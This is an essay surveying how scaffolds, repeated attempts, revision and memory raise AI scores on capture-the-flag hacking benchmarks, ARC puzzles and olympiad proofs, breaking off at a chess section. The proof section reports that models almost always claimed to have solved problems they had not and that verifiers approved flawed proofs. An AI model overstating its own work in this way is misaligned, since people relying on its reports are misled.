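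Turtayev and colleagues worried that the models had seen the benchmark during training, because an agent sometimes submitted a flag that belonged to a different task. They asked the agent to submit flags without solving anything. It got nine right, seven of them within two turns, which suggested that those tasks were simply easy. If the final agent's 81 successes include all nine, excluding those tasks leaves 72 successes on 76 tasks, still 95%. The check would not detect a model that had memorized how to solve a task but not its flag. Turtayev and colleagues concluded that the training data probably included part of the benchmark but that the gains were real. GPT-4o had the same training when it solved 26 tasks as when it solved 79, which supports their conclusion, although more turns and attempts also gave it more chances to recall something.

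### Ordinary and specialised agents

EnIGMA's designers had given their agent interactive tools, which let it work inside a program that stays open and waits for further input. Palisade banned such programs and still got a higher score, so Turtayev and colleagues concluded that strong results don't require them. The comparison supports that conclusion but doesn't show that the tools were useless. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists EnIGMA as having one attempt per task in its overview of earlier studies, while Palisade's agent had five. Palisade solved nine more tasks than EnIGMA, which is fewer than the 13 that extra attempts alone had added for GPT-4 and the 17 they had added for GPT-4o. Turtayev and colleagues also don't name the model behind EnIGMA's score.

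Wei and colleagues found further evidence that simple changes can raise scores considerably. They ran Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model, on 36 InterCode-CTF tasks, and it solved 58% on one attempt. Allowing more attempts or more turns raised the score, with diminishing returns. Having the model rewrite its own instructions after each failure worked even better. The score rose from 58% to at least 81% with less than $36 of computing. Wei and colleagues recommend that testers increase attempts and turns until the score stops rising, and show that it has.

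Allowing repeated attempts is fair on these tasks because the agent knows from the flag when it has succeeded, and the harness can restore the original files. Wei and colleagues point out that an attacker can't always start again. A login page may lock the account after a few failures, and then the single-attempt score is the relevant one.

Ample tools and attempts don't guarantee a high score. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a test in which OpenAI gave GPT-4o Kali Linux, ten attempts and up to 30 rounds of tool use, the same maximum number of rounds as Palisade's final agent. GPT-4o solved 19% of the high-school challenges. OpenAI used different challenges, with no general-skills or forensics categories, and they may have been harder. But Palisade's agent solved 39 of 41 tasks in reverse engineering and cryptography, which both sets include, so the difference in categories can't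 fully explain the gap. OpenAI's testers noted that GPT-4o sometimes printed large files that filled its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Palisade prevented this by capping the length of outputs.

In March 2025, Petrov and Volkov invited AI teams to two live competitions against humans. In the first, a custom agent that one team had developed over about 500 hours solved 19 of 20 challenges. Claude Code, an ordinary coding product with a prompt written for the event, had the tools these challenges required and also solved 19, while Palisade's own agent from December solved 14. In the second competition, the custom agent solved 20 of 62 challenges and Claude Code only 5. Petrov and Volkov explain that their setup for Claude Code was not designed to communicate with other machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required. Claude Code could still have attempted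 about 20 challenges, so this limitation probably doesn't explain all of its failures.

### Capture-the-flag benchmarks in 2026

InterCode-CTF stopped being useful for measuring leading models in 2025. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on a later model family, calls it too easy. Google's harder set of tasks, from the training company Hack The Box, was still too difficult, so Google could not tell from either set whether the new models had improved on the old ones.

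The strongest models have since saturated Cybench too, a benchmark of 40 professional-level challenges. *Section 3*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Mythos and Claude Opus 4.6 both solved every challenge they were given on the first attempt. Anthropic tested 35 of the 40 and considers the benchmark no longer informative enough about the strongest models. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), by contrast, finds that four models solved between 17% and 27% of Cybench with ten attempts, and takes this as evidence of the limits of frontier models. But those four included Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-Coder, which were far from the frontier by then.

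Testers can make an easy benchmark useful again by restricting the agent. *CT0* (2026) reports that the best systems went from under 20% to above 80% in two years on whole Cybench challenges with three attempts, and that the benchmark no longer separated them. *CT0* therefore tests models on smaller, guided steps, with one attempt and a small budget, and the strongest model scores 56.1%. This allows comparisons between models, but treating 56.1% as the limit of what the model can do would again underestimate its capability.

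InterCode-CTF still distinguishes between small models. Nordio and Lotto (2026), in *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks*, tested two versions of Google's Gemma 4 that fit in 6 GB of memory. The smaller version solved 14% of tasks with one attempt and 25% with five, and the larger solved 25% and 41%. Nordio and Lotto also built an agent in which one copy of the model plans and another carries out the commands. With the larger version, the agent solved 39% of tasks, compared with 38% for four ordinary attempts, and used about a fifth fewer tokens. With the smaller version, it solved fewer tasks than three ordinary attempts and used more tokens.

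With stronger models, an off-the-shelf agent can now solve challenges well above high-school level. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) returned to a set of challenges from an earlier experiment at the research institute RAND. Participants with chatbots from August 2025 and eight hours had almost never solved the harder ones. Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6, solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Both the models and the setup had changed, so the result doesn't show that the earlier models could have solved them. Sperisen and colleagues think that tests now need defenders who can detect and respond to attacks.

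## ARC puzzles answered once instead of through many candidate programs

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, filling in the result cell by cell. In one puzzle, a light-blue rectangle covers part of a symmetrical pattern, and the answer is the hidden part.

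*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience and prior knowledge into skill at unfamiliar tasks. A program that beats everyone at Go may owe its skill to vast amounts of practice, so its results don't show how quickly it could learn something else. Chollet designed ARC to test how efficiently a system learns. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering other puzzles should not help, and the rules require only basic notions such as objects and simple geometry. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a report by the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit Chollet co-founded that now runs the benchmark.

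Language models did very badly on ARC puzzles for years, scoring 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 and 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) reproduced. But in June 2024, *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (Greenblatt, 2024) reported solving 50% of a sample of the public puzzles with the same model. Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had GPT-4o write thousands of small programs for each puzzle and picked out those that worked on the example pairs.

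### Answering without a check

Chollet did not describe the test behind the 5%. ARC Prize's policy for these puzzles is to give the model the example pairs and the new grid, without tools or a scaffold, and take the grid it returns as its answer. The model has to find the rule and then write out possibly hundreds of cells without a mistake. It can't run the rule on the example pairs to see whether it is wrong.

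Programs that searched for rules did better than the early language models. In 2020, the winner of a contest with 913 teams solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written grid operations. Such a search quickly becomes impractical because the number of combinations multiplies with every added step. Greenblatt used GPT-4o to propose the programs instead.

### Greenblatt's method

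The model received each grid as an image and in several text versions. One listed every cell with its colour and a spreadsheet-style coordinate such as B3. Another grouped touching cells of the same colour into shapes, and a third listed the cells that changed between the input and the output. The prompt also contained several worked examples, for which Greenblatt wrote by hand the reasoning from the grids to a rule and from the rule to Python code. Including images, the prompt was about 30,000 tokens long. He wrote separate prompts for puzzles where the grid changes size and puzzles where it doesn't.

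GPT-4o then wrote about 5,000 programs per puzzle. The software ran each one on the example inputs and compared the results with the example outputs. If few or none of the programs matched, it took the 12 that came closest, showed GPT-4o how each one's output differed from the correct grid, and asked for corrected versions, which gave about 3,000 more programs. Finally, it took the programs that reproduced all the examples, ran them on the new grid, and used the three most common results as the three guesses the rules then allowed.

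Greenblatt reported these scores at various stages, on a sample of 100 puzzles that he had not used to develop the method:

| Setup | Programs per puzzle | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt, with plain text grids | 1,024 | 25% |
| Best prompt, with richer text grids | 1,024 | 30% |
| Best prompt | 2,048 | 34% |
| Four prompts combined | 5,120 | 37% |
| Four prompts and revision | about 8,160 | 50% |

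With 100 puzzles, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so the smaller differences may be noise. The 13-point gain from revision is less likely to be. It is also much larger than the gain expected from 3,000 more unrevised programs, which would have added only about 2 points, since each doubling of the number of programs added about 3. Greenblatt estimated that reaching 50% without revision would have taken 100,000 programs per puzzle, even with the best prompt. Like GPT-4 Turbo with a debugger, GPT-4o could often fix a nearly correct program when shown what had gone wrong.

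### Why thousands of attempts help, and why they need a filter

If a model has a 0.1% chance of writing a correct program for some puzzle, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent programs is correct (pass@k with k = 1,000) is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 2,000 programs it is 86%, and with 8,000 it is over 99.9%. But if the chance per program is only 1 in 100,000, 8,000 programs contain a correct one less than 8% of the time.

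For any one puzzle, extra programs help a great deal over a certain range and hardly at all outside it. Accuracy across a whole set of puzzles can still rise steadily, as Greenblatt's did, if the puzzles differ enormously in difficulty. His gain of three percentage points per doubling of the number of programs is about ten points per tenfold increase. That would happen if about a tenth of the puzzles had success rates per program between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, another tenth had rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and so on.

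Picking one of the 1,000 programs at random would bring the success rate back to 0.1%. But each ARC puzzle's examples can filter out most wrong programs, because a wrong program will rarely reproduce three complete grids by accident. A program can still fit every example and fail on the new grid, for instance if its rule happens to match the right one in the cases shown, which is one reason to hold a vote.

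People also check their hunches against the examples, so the filter doesn't make the retest unfair. In its discussion of OpenAI's o1 model, ARC Prize said that, in general, accuracy keeps rising with the logarithm of computing power as long as the search has an external check that contains the answer.

### From 50% on public puzzles to 43% on hidden ones

The 50% score may have been inflated, because the public puzzles and their answers were on GitHub and GPT-4o had probably seen them in training. ARC Prize later ran the method on its semi-private set, which it keeps off the web but sends to model providers during testing. The method scored 43% on that set, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

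The seven-point drop is little evidence of memorisation. The semi-private run used 2,048 programs per puzzle, a quarter as many as the public run, and that difference alone would account for about six points. ARC Prize also considers the semi-private puzzles somewhat harder. The 43% score is more than eight times Chollet's 5%, although he didn't specify which puzzles his figure referred to.

Greenblatt had to qualify his title's claim to the state of the art ("SoTA"). He had compared his 50% with the previous best of 34%, but the 34% was a score on private puzzles, and readers pointed out that the earlier system scored about 52% on public ones. Greenblatt agreed that he would not have made the claim had he known this. The 43% score then supported much of the claim. In *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, Berman describes that score as the state of the art for systems that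 could use commercial models.

Greenblatt spent six days and about $40,000 on the retest, and used over 1,000 times as much computing per puzzle as earlier entrants. Their methods might also have improved with a bigger budget.

People solved about 85% of the puzzles in ARC's easier training set, and Greenblatt's method solved 72%. Nobody had measured how well people did on the harder public test set, but Greenblatt guessed that typical online workers would solve about 70%. Some of these puzzles are difficult. Readers of his post argued over the one with the light-blue rectangle, because the mirror image of the covered piece lies partly outside the grid. One reader thought the puzzle had no unique answer until another found a different symmetry that settled it.

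### Failures of sight

Some of GPT-4o's failures came mostly from poor vision rather than weak reasoning. When Greenblatt asked it to describe the images, it often named the wrong colours or shapes. It could not read cell colours at all in grids larger than 12 by 12, and did poorly even at 8 by 8. A person who saw that badly would struggle with simple puzzles too. Greenblatt suggests that readers try a few from a text description alone, without drawing the grid.

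His richer text versions were meant to make up for this. With 1,024 programs per puzzle, they raised the score from 25% to 30%. The combined prompts reached 37% with 5,120 programs, and he estimated that the first prompt would have needed 43,000 to match that. He changed the worked examples at the same time, so these figures don't isolate the effect of grid format. GPT-4o also made simple coding mistakes, such as placing a shape one cell too far to the left, which would make a program fail even if the rule behind it was right.

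Greenblatt thought vision was the largest of these weaknesses and that fixing them would raise the score substantially. He thought they only partly explained the model's performance, because the model was also "very dumb". A smart person with only the text versions, in his view, could have beaten it by spending a long time on each puzzle.

### An ability of the model or of the search?

Chollet had argued that ARC puzzles are easy and require little knowledge, and that language models fail at them because they can't rely on memory. He said such models were "not really synthesizing new programs on the fly". Greenblatt replied that, given his result, three claims can't all be true: that solving half of these puzzles takes at least a little learning on the spot, that picking from about 6,000 programs doesn't amount to learning, and that language models never learn while they are running. He rejected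 the third.

Chollet saw no contradiction, because generating many programs, running them and keeping those that work is program synthesis, a method he had long recommended. He had described a language model as a source of intuition that keeps the search manageable by pointing it to the right region. He classed the combination as "neurosymbolic", like AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go player, which paired a neural network with a search through possible moves. Greenblatt objected that if running Python is enough to make a system neurosymbolic, the claim that AI needs neurosymbolic methods has very little content. Human software engineers are also much worse at their job without a computer to run their code.

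Another objection was that a person had studied the puzzles, devised a strategy and given GPT-4o only part of the work. Greenblatt answered that he had mainly compensated for GPT-4o's poor vision and supplied worked examples, roughly as schools do for people.

The numbers support Greenblatt's view of how much the model contributed. Ten colours can fill four cells in 10,000 ways, so 8,000 blind guesses might not get even four cells right, and an answer can have hundreds. Random Python programs would do no better. GPT-4o must have narrowed the possibilities enormously before the filter was applied. But for many of the puzzles it found a correct program only once in hundreds or thousands of tries, which is very different from how people solve them. The 5% figure understated what GPT-4o could contribute to a solution, while the 43% figure is weak evidence of how well it would do on a task that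 has no examples to check against. Greenblatt warned that this much elicitation might not carry over to more realistic tasks.

### Models that answer directly

One participant in the discussion said that if a language model scored highly by simply reading the puzzles and returning the answers, that would disprove the claim that neurosymbolic methods are necessary. In December 2024, Berman's system reached 53.6% on the semi-private set by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet write programs and then deriving new ones from the best over several generations. That same week, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. A 172-fold increase is about 7.4 doublings, so each doubling added an average of 1.6 points, roughly half of what Greenblatt had seen.

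o3 was a new model that OpenAI had trained on ARC's public training puzzles, so its score doesn't show that anyone had underestimated GPT-4o. By November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, several models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had scored 98.5% without running programs or using tools.

It is less clear whether this refutes Chollet. The new models reason at length before they answer, and *ARC-AGI-3* attributes the breakthrough to this reasoning. Models that answer without it still did poorly on the original puzzles in March 2026. On this view, language models needed something like a search, and developers have since trained them to do it in their own reasoning.

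ARC Prize also suspects that training has made the puzzles less novel to models. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and learn from the correct solutions. In one of ARC Prize's tests, Gemini 3 Deep Think called the number 3 green and 6 magenta. Those colours match ARC's colour code, but the prompt had mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark.

In March 2025, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, with puzzles that take people about five minutes each. Methods like Greenblatt's did well on it for a while. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls them refinement loops, because the system proposes a solution to a puzzle, then repeatedly gets feedback and improves it. In September 2025, Berman's new system reached 29.4% by refining instructions in plain English instead of code. Eric Pang's system, which kept a growing library of useful programs, reached 26.0% for about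 an eighth of the cost. By December, Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score ARC Prize had verified for a commercial model without such a loop, 37.6%.

Models that answer directly have since caught up here too. GPT-6.2 leads with 95.8%. Google's best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scores 94.2%, and Anthropic's best, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 93.8%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that even in the annual competition, where systems must run offline, the winning score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in December 2026.

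### ARC-AGI-3 and the missing memory

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells and has a few keys to press or cells to click, with no instructions or stated goal. Each level's score is a good human player's action count divided by the model's, then squared, so a model that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 gets 1%, even if it finishes the level.

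At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest official score, 0.50%, and GPT-5.4 had 0.20%. ARC Prize had given the models a three-line prompt and no tools, on the grounds that a generally intelligent system shouldn't need a scaffold built for the task. To save money, it also stopped a model that used five times as many actions on a level as a typical human. ARC Prize calls the effect negligible, since solving a level that slowly would earn at most 4% for it. That seems right for a strong model, but 4% is large compared with a top score of 0.50%, and a stopped model never reaches the later levels.

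ARC Prize had evidence for its distrust of scaffolds. It hired researchers to build scaffolds for three of the public games, then tested them on games the researchers hadn't seen. With a scaffold from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the scaffold. ARC Prize concluded that the models could read the grids well enough, and that scores achieved with specially built scaffolds don't measure general progress.

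ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 runs and attributed the low scores to faulty reasoning. The models often understood an action's immediate effect but misunderstood the game as a whole. However, the standard setup deleted a model's private reasoning after every action, which could cause this kind of confusion. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The setup also dropped the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

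OpenAI reran the public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning, and the other summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but the settings contain nothing about the games. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet ruled out scaffolds made for the benchmark but allowed general settings that every customer can use, provided that testers report them along with the cost.

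ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, both ways on the semi-private games. In its Standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own memory features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for each level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
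| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard setup at maximum effort, and each adapter run cost less than its Standard counterpart. The Standard score was also higher with reasoning off than at the low setting, perhaps because a model that can't reason privately writes more of its thinking into the notes, which the Standard setup preserves.

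The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that the 99.9% belongs to an assembled system, while OpenAI sells a model. It adds that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard setup. The proper comparison is with Astra's own Standard score, 62.7%. This is a good argument about how much the models improved between July and September, but the 99.9% adapter score seems a fairer measure of what Astra can do, because human players remember what they were thinking one move ago and any developer can switch on the same features.

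ARC Prize now reports results both with the Standard setup and with the adapter. It maintains that a future general intelligence should manage with the Standard setup, and it does not consider Astra a general intelligence. It had expected models to need many more actions than people even after the models learned to finish the games. But with the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

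Outside teams have raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score much further than OpenAI did. Zeng, Wang and colleagues built a scaffold called Schema, described in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, that applies Greenblatt's principle to games. The model writes the rules of the game as a program, tests the program against everything that has happened so far, and uses it to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with an official score of 13.33%. When a game scored below 80, Zeng and colleagues reran it at a higher effort level and kept the better result, which somewhat inflates the total.

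The larger problem is that anyone can study the public games while building a scaffold. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize submitted a scaffold that replays human solutions, and it scored 95.3%. Schema doesn't replay human solutions, and its score is strong evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol could play these games far better than the official result suggested. How much of the gain would carry over to hidden games is unknown, and ARC Prize's documents are inconsistent about whether those games are harder or easier than the public ones.

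The newest official scores on ARC-AGI-3, all from November 2026, are 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. Faisal notes that GPT-6.2 used a provider adapter. Part of the rise since March may come from training on similar games. The Decoder raised this possibility in July, when Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, because Anthropic had developed the model after the format became public. On a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 did no better than Kimi K3 or its predecessor Fable 5, within the margin of error.

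Smaller models still score very low on the games. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small solves 81.7% of ARC-AGI-2 but scores 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's overview lists these scores without the setup used for each, so it doesn't show whether such a model fails to understand the games or keeps forgetting what it has worked out.

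## Olympiad proofs without checking and revision

In the hacking and ARC tests, an external check, such as a flag or a set of example grids, showed which attempt had worked. A written proof has no such check, so someone has to read it and judge whether every step follows. In 2025, language models did badly at writing proofs for mathematical olympiads, the hardest competitions for school students. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then solved five of the six problems in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) when two researchers had it criticise and revise its own work.

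### MathArena's tests

MathArena, a project based at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, tests models on competition problems within hours or days of the problems' release, before a model could have trained on them. In March 2025 the team used the USA Mathematical Olympiad, which has six problems worth seven points each. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of this test. Each model wrote four proofs per problem, and four experienced olympiad mathematicians graded them, with two marking each problem independently.

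Seven of the eleven models scored below 5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.3 points out of 42, or about 25%. The highest score was 30%, from a version of DeepSeek-R1 released two months after the competition. The models often skipped essential steps by calling them trivial, or assumed that a pattern in small cases held in general. They also almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas human contestants usually know when they haven't.

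Petrov and colleagues also had models grade the proofs, using a marking scheme and a correct solution. Human judges gave o3-mini's proofs an average of 0.9 points out of 42, while o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5. This gap gave reason to doubt any method in which a model checks its own work.

For the IMO in July, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, gave the models more help by having each one write 32 proofs per problem and compare them in a knockout tournament. Only the winning proof went to the human judges, and the team averaged the scores over four runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the models available at the time, with 13.3 points, or about 32%. GPT-5, which the team added later, scored 16.0, still short of the 19 needed for a bronze medal. One judge looked through some of the unselected proofs and estimated that scores would have been under 10% without the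 tournament.

Some of the press coverage made the results sound even worse. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* reported that none of the first five models tested had produced a completely correct solution. But Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* credits Gemini with solving one problem, counting the best of its four answers. Its author had argued in March that models like o3-mini already had much of what they needed to solve the USA olympiad problems, and that minor improvements could probably supply the rest.

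### Huang and Yang's pipeline

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*, thought that one obstacle was the limit on how long the model could reason. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 tokens of reasoning per reply, and proving even a trivial fact might take a few thousand. Its first drafts almost always used up the whole allowance. Huang and Yang therefore split the work into separate calls to the model:

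1. The model writes a solution. The prompt puts rigour above getting the final answer, and asks for a partial result if the model can't complete the proof.
2. The model reviews and improves its draft, with a new allowance of 32,768 tokens.
3. The same model, now prompted as a verifier, checks the proof line by line and lists the faults without trying to repair them. It separates critical errors, which break the argument, from justification gaps, where a claim may be true but needs a better proof.
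4. The model reviews the list, to weed out mistaken complaints.
5. The model corrects the proof, or explains a passage more clearly if it disagrees with a complaint. The proof then goes back to the verifier.

The pipeline accepts a proof only if it passes the verifier five times. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it produced solutions to Problems 1 to 5. Five complete solutions are worth 35 points, or 83%, which was enough for a gold medal that year. (Huang and Yang give the score as about 85.7%, which would be 36 points, without explaining the extra one.)

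In a later version of their paper, Huang and Yang report that Grok 4 and GPT-5 solved the same five problems with the same pipeline. Grok 4 improved the most, having scored only 5.0 points in MathArena's published table. Many of its first replies there gave an answer with no explanation, so the test partly measured whether the model would write a proof at all. Huang and Yang cite a higher MathArena score for Grok 4, 21.4%, but that is still far below five solved problems.

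All three models failed on Problem 6. Gemini's attempt relied on a false claim about where tiles could lie on a grid.

### Why revision can achieve more than repetition

Suppose a proof has five difficult steps and a model gets each one right half the time. A single draft is right with probability 1/32, or about 3%, and five independent drafts include a right one about 15% of the time. Now suppose a verifier finds the wrong steps and the model rewrites only those, again with even odds on each. After four rounds of revision, or five drafts in total, each step is right with probability 31/32, and the whole proof is right with probability (31/32)⁵, or about 85%. Revision does better because it keeps the steps that are already correct.

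For Problem 3, Huang and Yang generated 20 first drafts, hoping that at least one would overlap substantially with a correct proof and could be repaired in the later steps.

Independent attempts can also be less varied than the calculation assumes. On the USA olympiad, models often tried the same wrong strategy all four times. Revision doesn't necessarily fix this, because a verifier may find a broken step without detecting that the whole approach is hopeless. In *Escaping the Cognitive Well*, Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) call the result a "cognitive plateau", in which the grader keeps pointing out flaws, the solver keeps failing to fix them all, and the score hardly moves.

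The calculation also assumes a reliable verifier. Checking a proof should be easier than finding one, since the verifier only has to determine whether each line follows from the ones before. Huang and Yang had used their verifier for some time before the IMO and observed that it seldom missed a critical error, but they did not measure how often it did.

### Hints, grading and cost

In the first version of the experiment, Huang and Yang added a sentence to two of the problems, suggesting induction for Problem 1 and analytic geometry for Problem 2. They acknowledged that these were hints, but argued that both methods are very general and that a system with several agents would have assigned an agent to each method anyway. The other three solutions alone are worth 21 points, or 50%, well above MathArena's figure.

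The hint for Problem 2 may have helped a lot. Gemini had scored zero on it in all four of MathArena's runs, but with the hint its first draft was correct except for small calculation mistakes, which the verifier caught. Huang and Yang later removed both hints, changed nothing else and still got solutions to both problems. This took more computing, though they don't say how much.

A more serious objection is that no independent judge graded Huang and Yang's IMO proofs. Google and OpenAI announced gold-medal results that same month with models they had not released. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI's model worked under the contestants' time limits, without tools or the internet. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that the IMO's own graders marked its model's proofs. Huang and Yang instead published every proof word for word so that readers could check them. They did not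 publish a success rate, so their result shows that the models could solve these problems but not how often they would.

MathArena then ran Huang and Yang's public code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, which was a better test because it took place after the code came out. The pipeline scored 94.5%, which would have placed it third among 434 human participants. Gemini on its own scored 57.7%, equivalent to 92nd place.

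The pipeline probably cost far more than MathArena's tournament. MathArena spent about $108 on each run of Gemini through the six IMO problems, or $18 per problem. Dang and colleagues estimate that Huang and Yang's pipeline, when allowed up to 100 runs, costs about $372 per problem on a harder benchmark and at most $1,920. Some of the improvement on the IMO may therefore come from extra computing, and nobody has compared the two methods on those problems with equal budgets.

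Another objection in Scientific American's article was that generating many solutions and submitting the best makes the comparison with students unfair. That is a fair point about medals, but the result is still evidence of what the model can do. Neither the tournament nor the pipeline had an answer key, so the model had to recognise a good proof by itself, and a user could run either method on a new problem in the same way.

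### Verifiers that accept wrong proofs

Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, tested the pipeline on 60 problems, with human experts grading the proofs. The team, from Google DeepMind, used Huang and Yang's code with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each run could go through up to 30 rounds of checking and correction, and the system could make up to 100 runs per problem until one returned an accepted proof. The improvement was much smaller than on the IMO:

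| Problems | Gemini 2.5 Pro, single call | With the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Basic set (30) | 55.2% | 69.5% |
| Advanced set (30) | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| – New problems (18) | 15.9% | 17.5% |
| – Altered IMO 2024 problems (6) | 7.1% | 19.1% |
| – USA olympiad 2025 (6) | 33.3% | 52.4% |

On the advanced set, the pipeline gained 15 points out of a possible 210, and only two of those came from the 18 new problems. Luong and colleagues suspect that some models and systems are overfitted to known problems. Overfitting can't explain the results on the IMO or the university competition, because those problems were also new. The new problems in the advanced set may have been harder for Gemini than those were.

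The pipeline nevertheless accepted a proof for 28 of the 30 advanced problems. It scored 52 points in total, which is enough for at most seven perfect proofs, so at least 21 of the 28 must have been incomplete or wrong.

The number of runs helps explain this. If a flawed proof has a 30% chance of passing each check and the checks are independent, it passes five in a row only 0.24% of the time. But if each of 100 runs produces one such proof, the chance that at least one is accepted is 22%. If the chance of passing each check is 60%, at least one false acceptance is almost certain. When the model can solve the problem, a correct proof is likely to turn up first, but otherwise extra runs only make it more likely that a wrong proof is accepted.

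Dang and colleagues use the term "cognitive well" for the state in which solver and verifier agree on a wrong proof. When they ran Huang and Yang's pipeline once on the advanced set, it accepted proofs for 15 of the 30 problems. An automatic grader with reference solutions marked 14 of these proofs correct and one wrong. The grader misses some errors that human experts catch, so the true number of wrong proofs may be higher.

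The proof that the automatic grader rejected contained two partial results and a statement that the model had not found a complete solution. The solver's prompt had instructed the model to include such a statement when its solution was incomplete. The verifier apparently checked whether the partial results were true but not whether they solved the problem. It accepted the proof in six of 20 repeated checks, but never accepted it after Dang and colleagues deleted the statement.

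One pipeline isolates the unproved claims on which a stalled proof depends. Copies of the model that haven't seen the proof then try to prove each claim and its opposite. If the opposite turns out to be true, this shows that the solver's approach can't work. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the pipeline scored 55% on the advanced set, while a version that could only solve, check and revise scored 34.3%, even with ample compute.

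Dang and colleagues think that isolation helps partly because seeing a flawed proof impairs the model's judgement, but their evidence for this is weak. They retested 73 claims with and without material from the original attempts. The model settled 30 in isolation and 25 with the extra material. It settled 20 claims only in isolation, so it must have settled 15 only with the material. A difference of 20 to 15 could easily be chance.

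A strict verifier seems useful even if its marks are inaccurate. One grader that Dang and colleagues tested matched human marks only 28.1% of the time, compared with 49.8% for a version that was also given other attempts at the problem. The less accurate grader still worked better in the pipeline because it approved 17.2% of bad proofs, while the other approved 26.9%. Wrong approvals matter more because they end the search with a bad proof, whereas rejecting a good proof leads to another round of work.

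### AI proofs in late 2026

Newer models still scored much higher when their answers were checked. In Dang and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23.8% on the advanced set with one call and 85.7% with their pipeline. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 87.6% with the pipeline, at about $9 per problem.

The scores from 2025 don't show what AI can do now. Leading models have since scored perfectly on the 2026 IMO, according to Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*. Cline, which makes a coding agent, found that even DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap open model, scored 30 out of 42 on those problems, one point above the gold cutoff. The graders didn't know which model had written each proof.

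Testers have moved on to research mathematics, where outside criticism still helps. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes a 2026 test of ten problems. The best system, a ChatGPT model that could consult other companies' models when it got stuck, solved six or seven. By December 2026, AI systems had also proved results that mathematicians had sought for decades.

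## Chess played through chat instead of game notation

In 2023, ChatGPT could rarely finish a game of chess without breaking the rules. Another OpenAI model of the same generation played like a good club player when people gave it the moves as an unfinished game record instead of a conversation. A year later, a blogger got a chat model to play almost as well by changing the prompt. The chess ratings of newer models still vary with how the tester presents the game.

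### ChatGPT's reputation at chess

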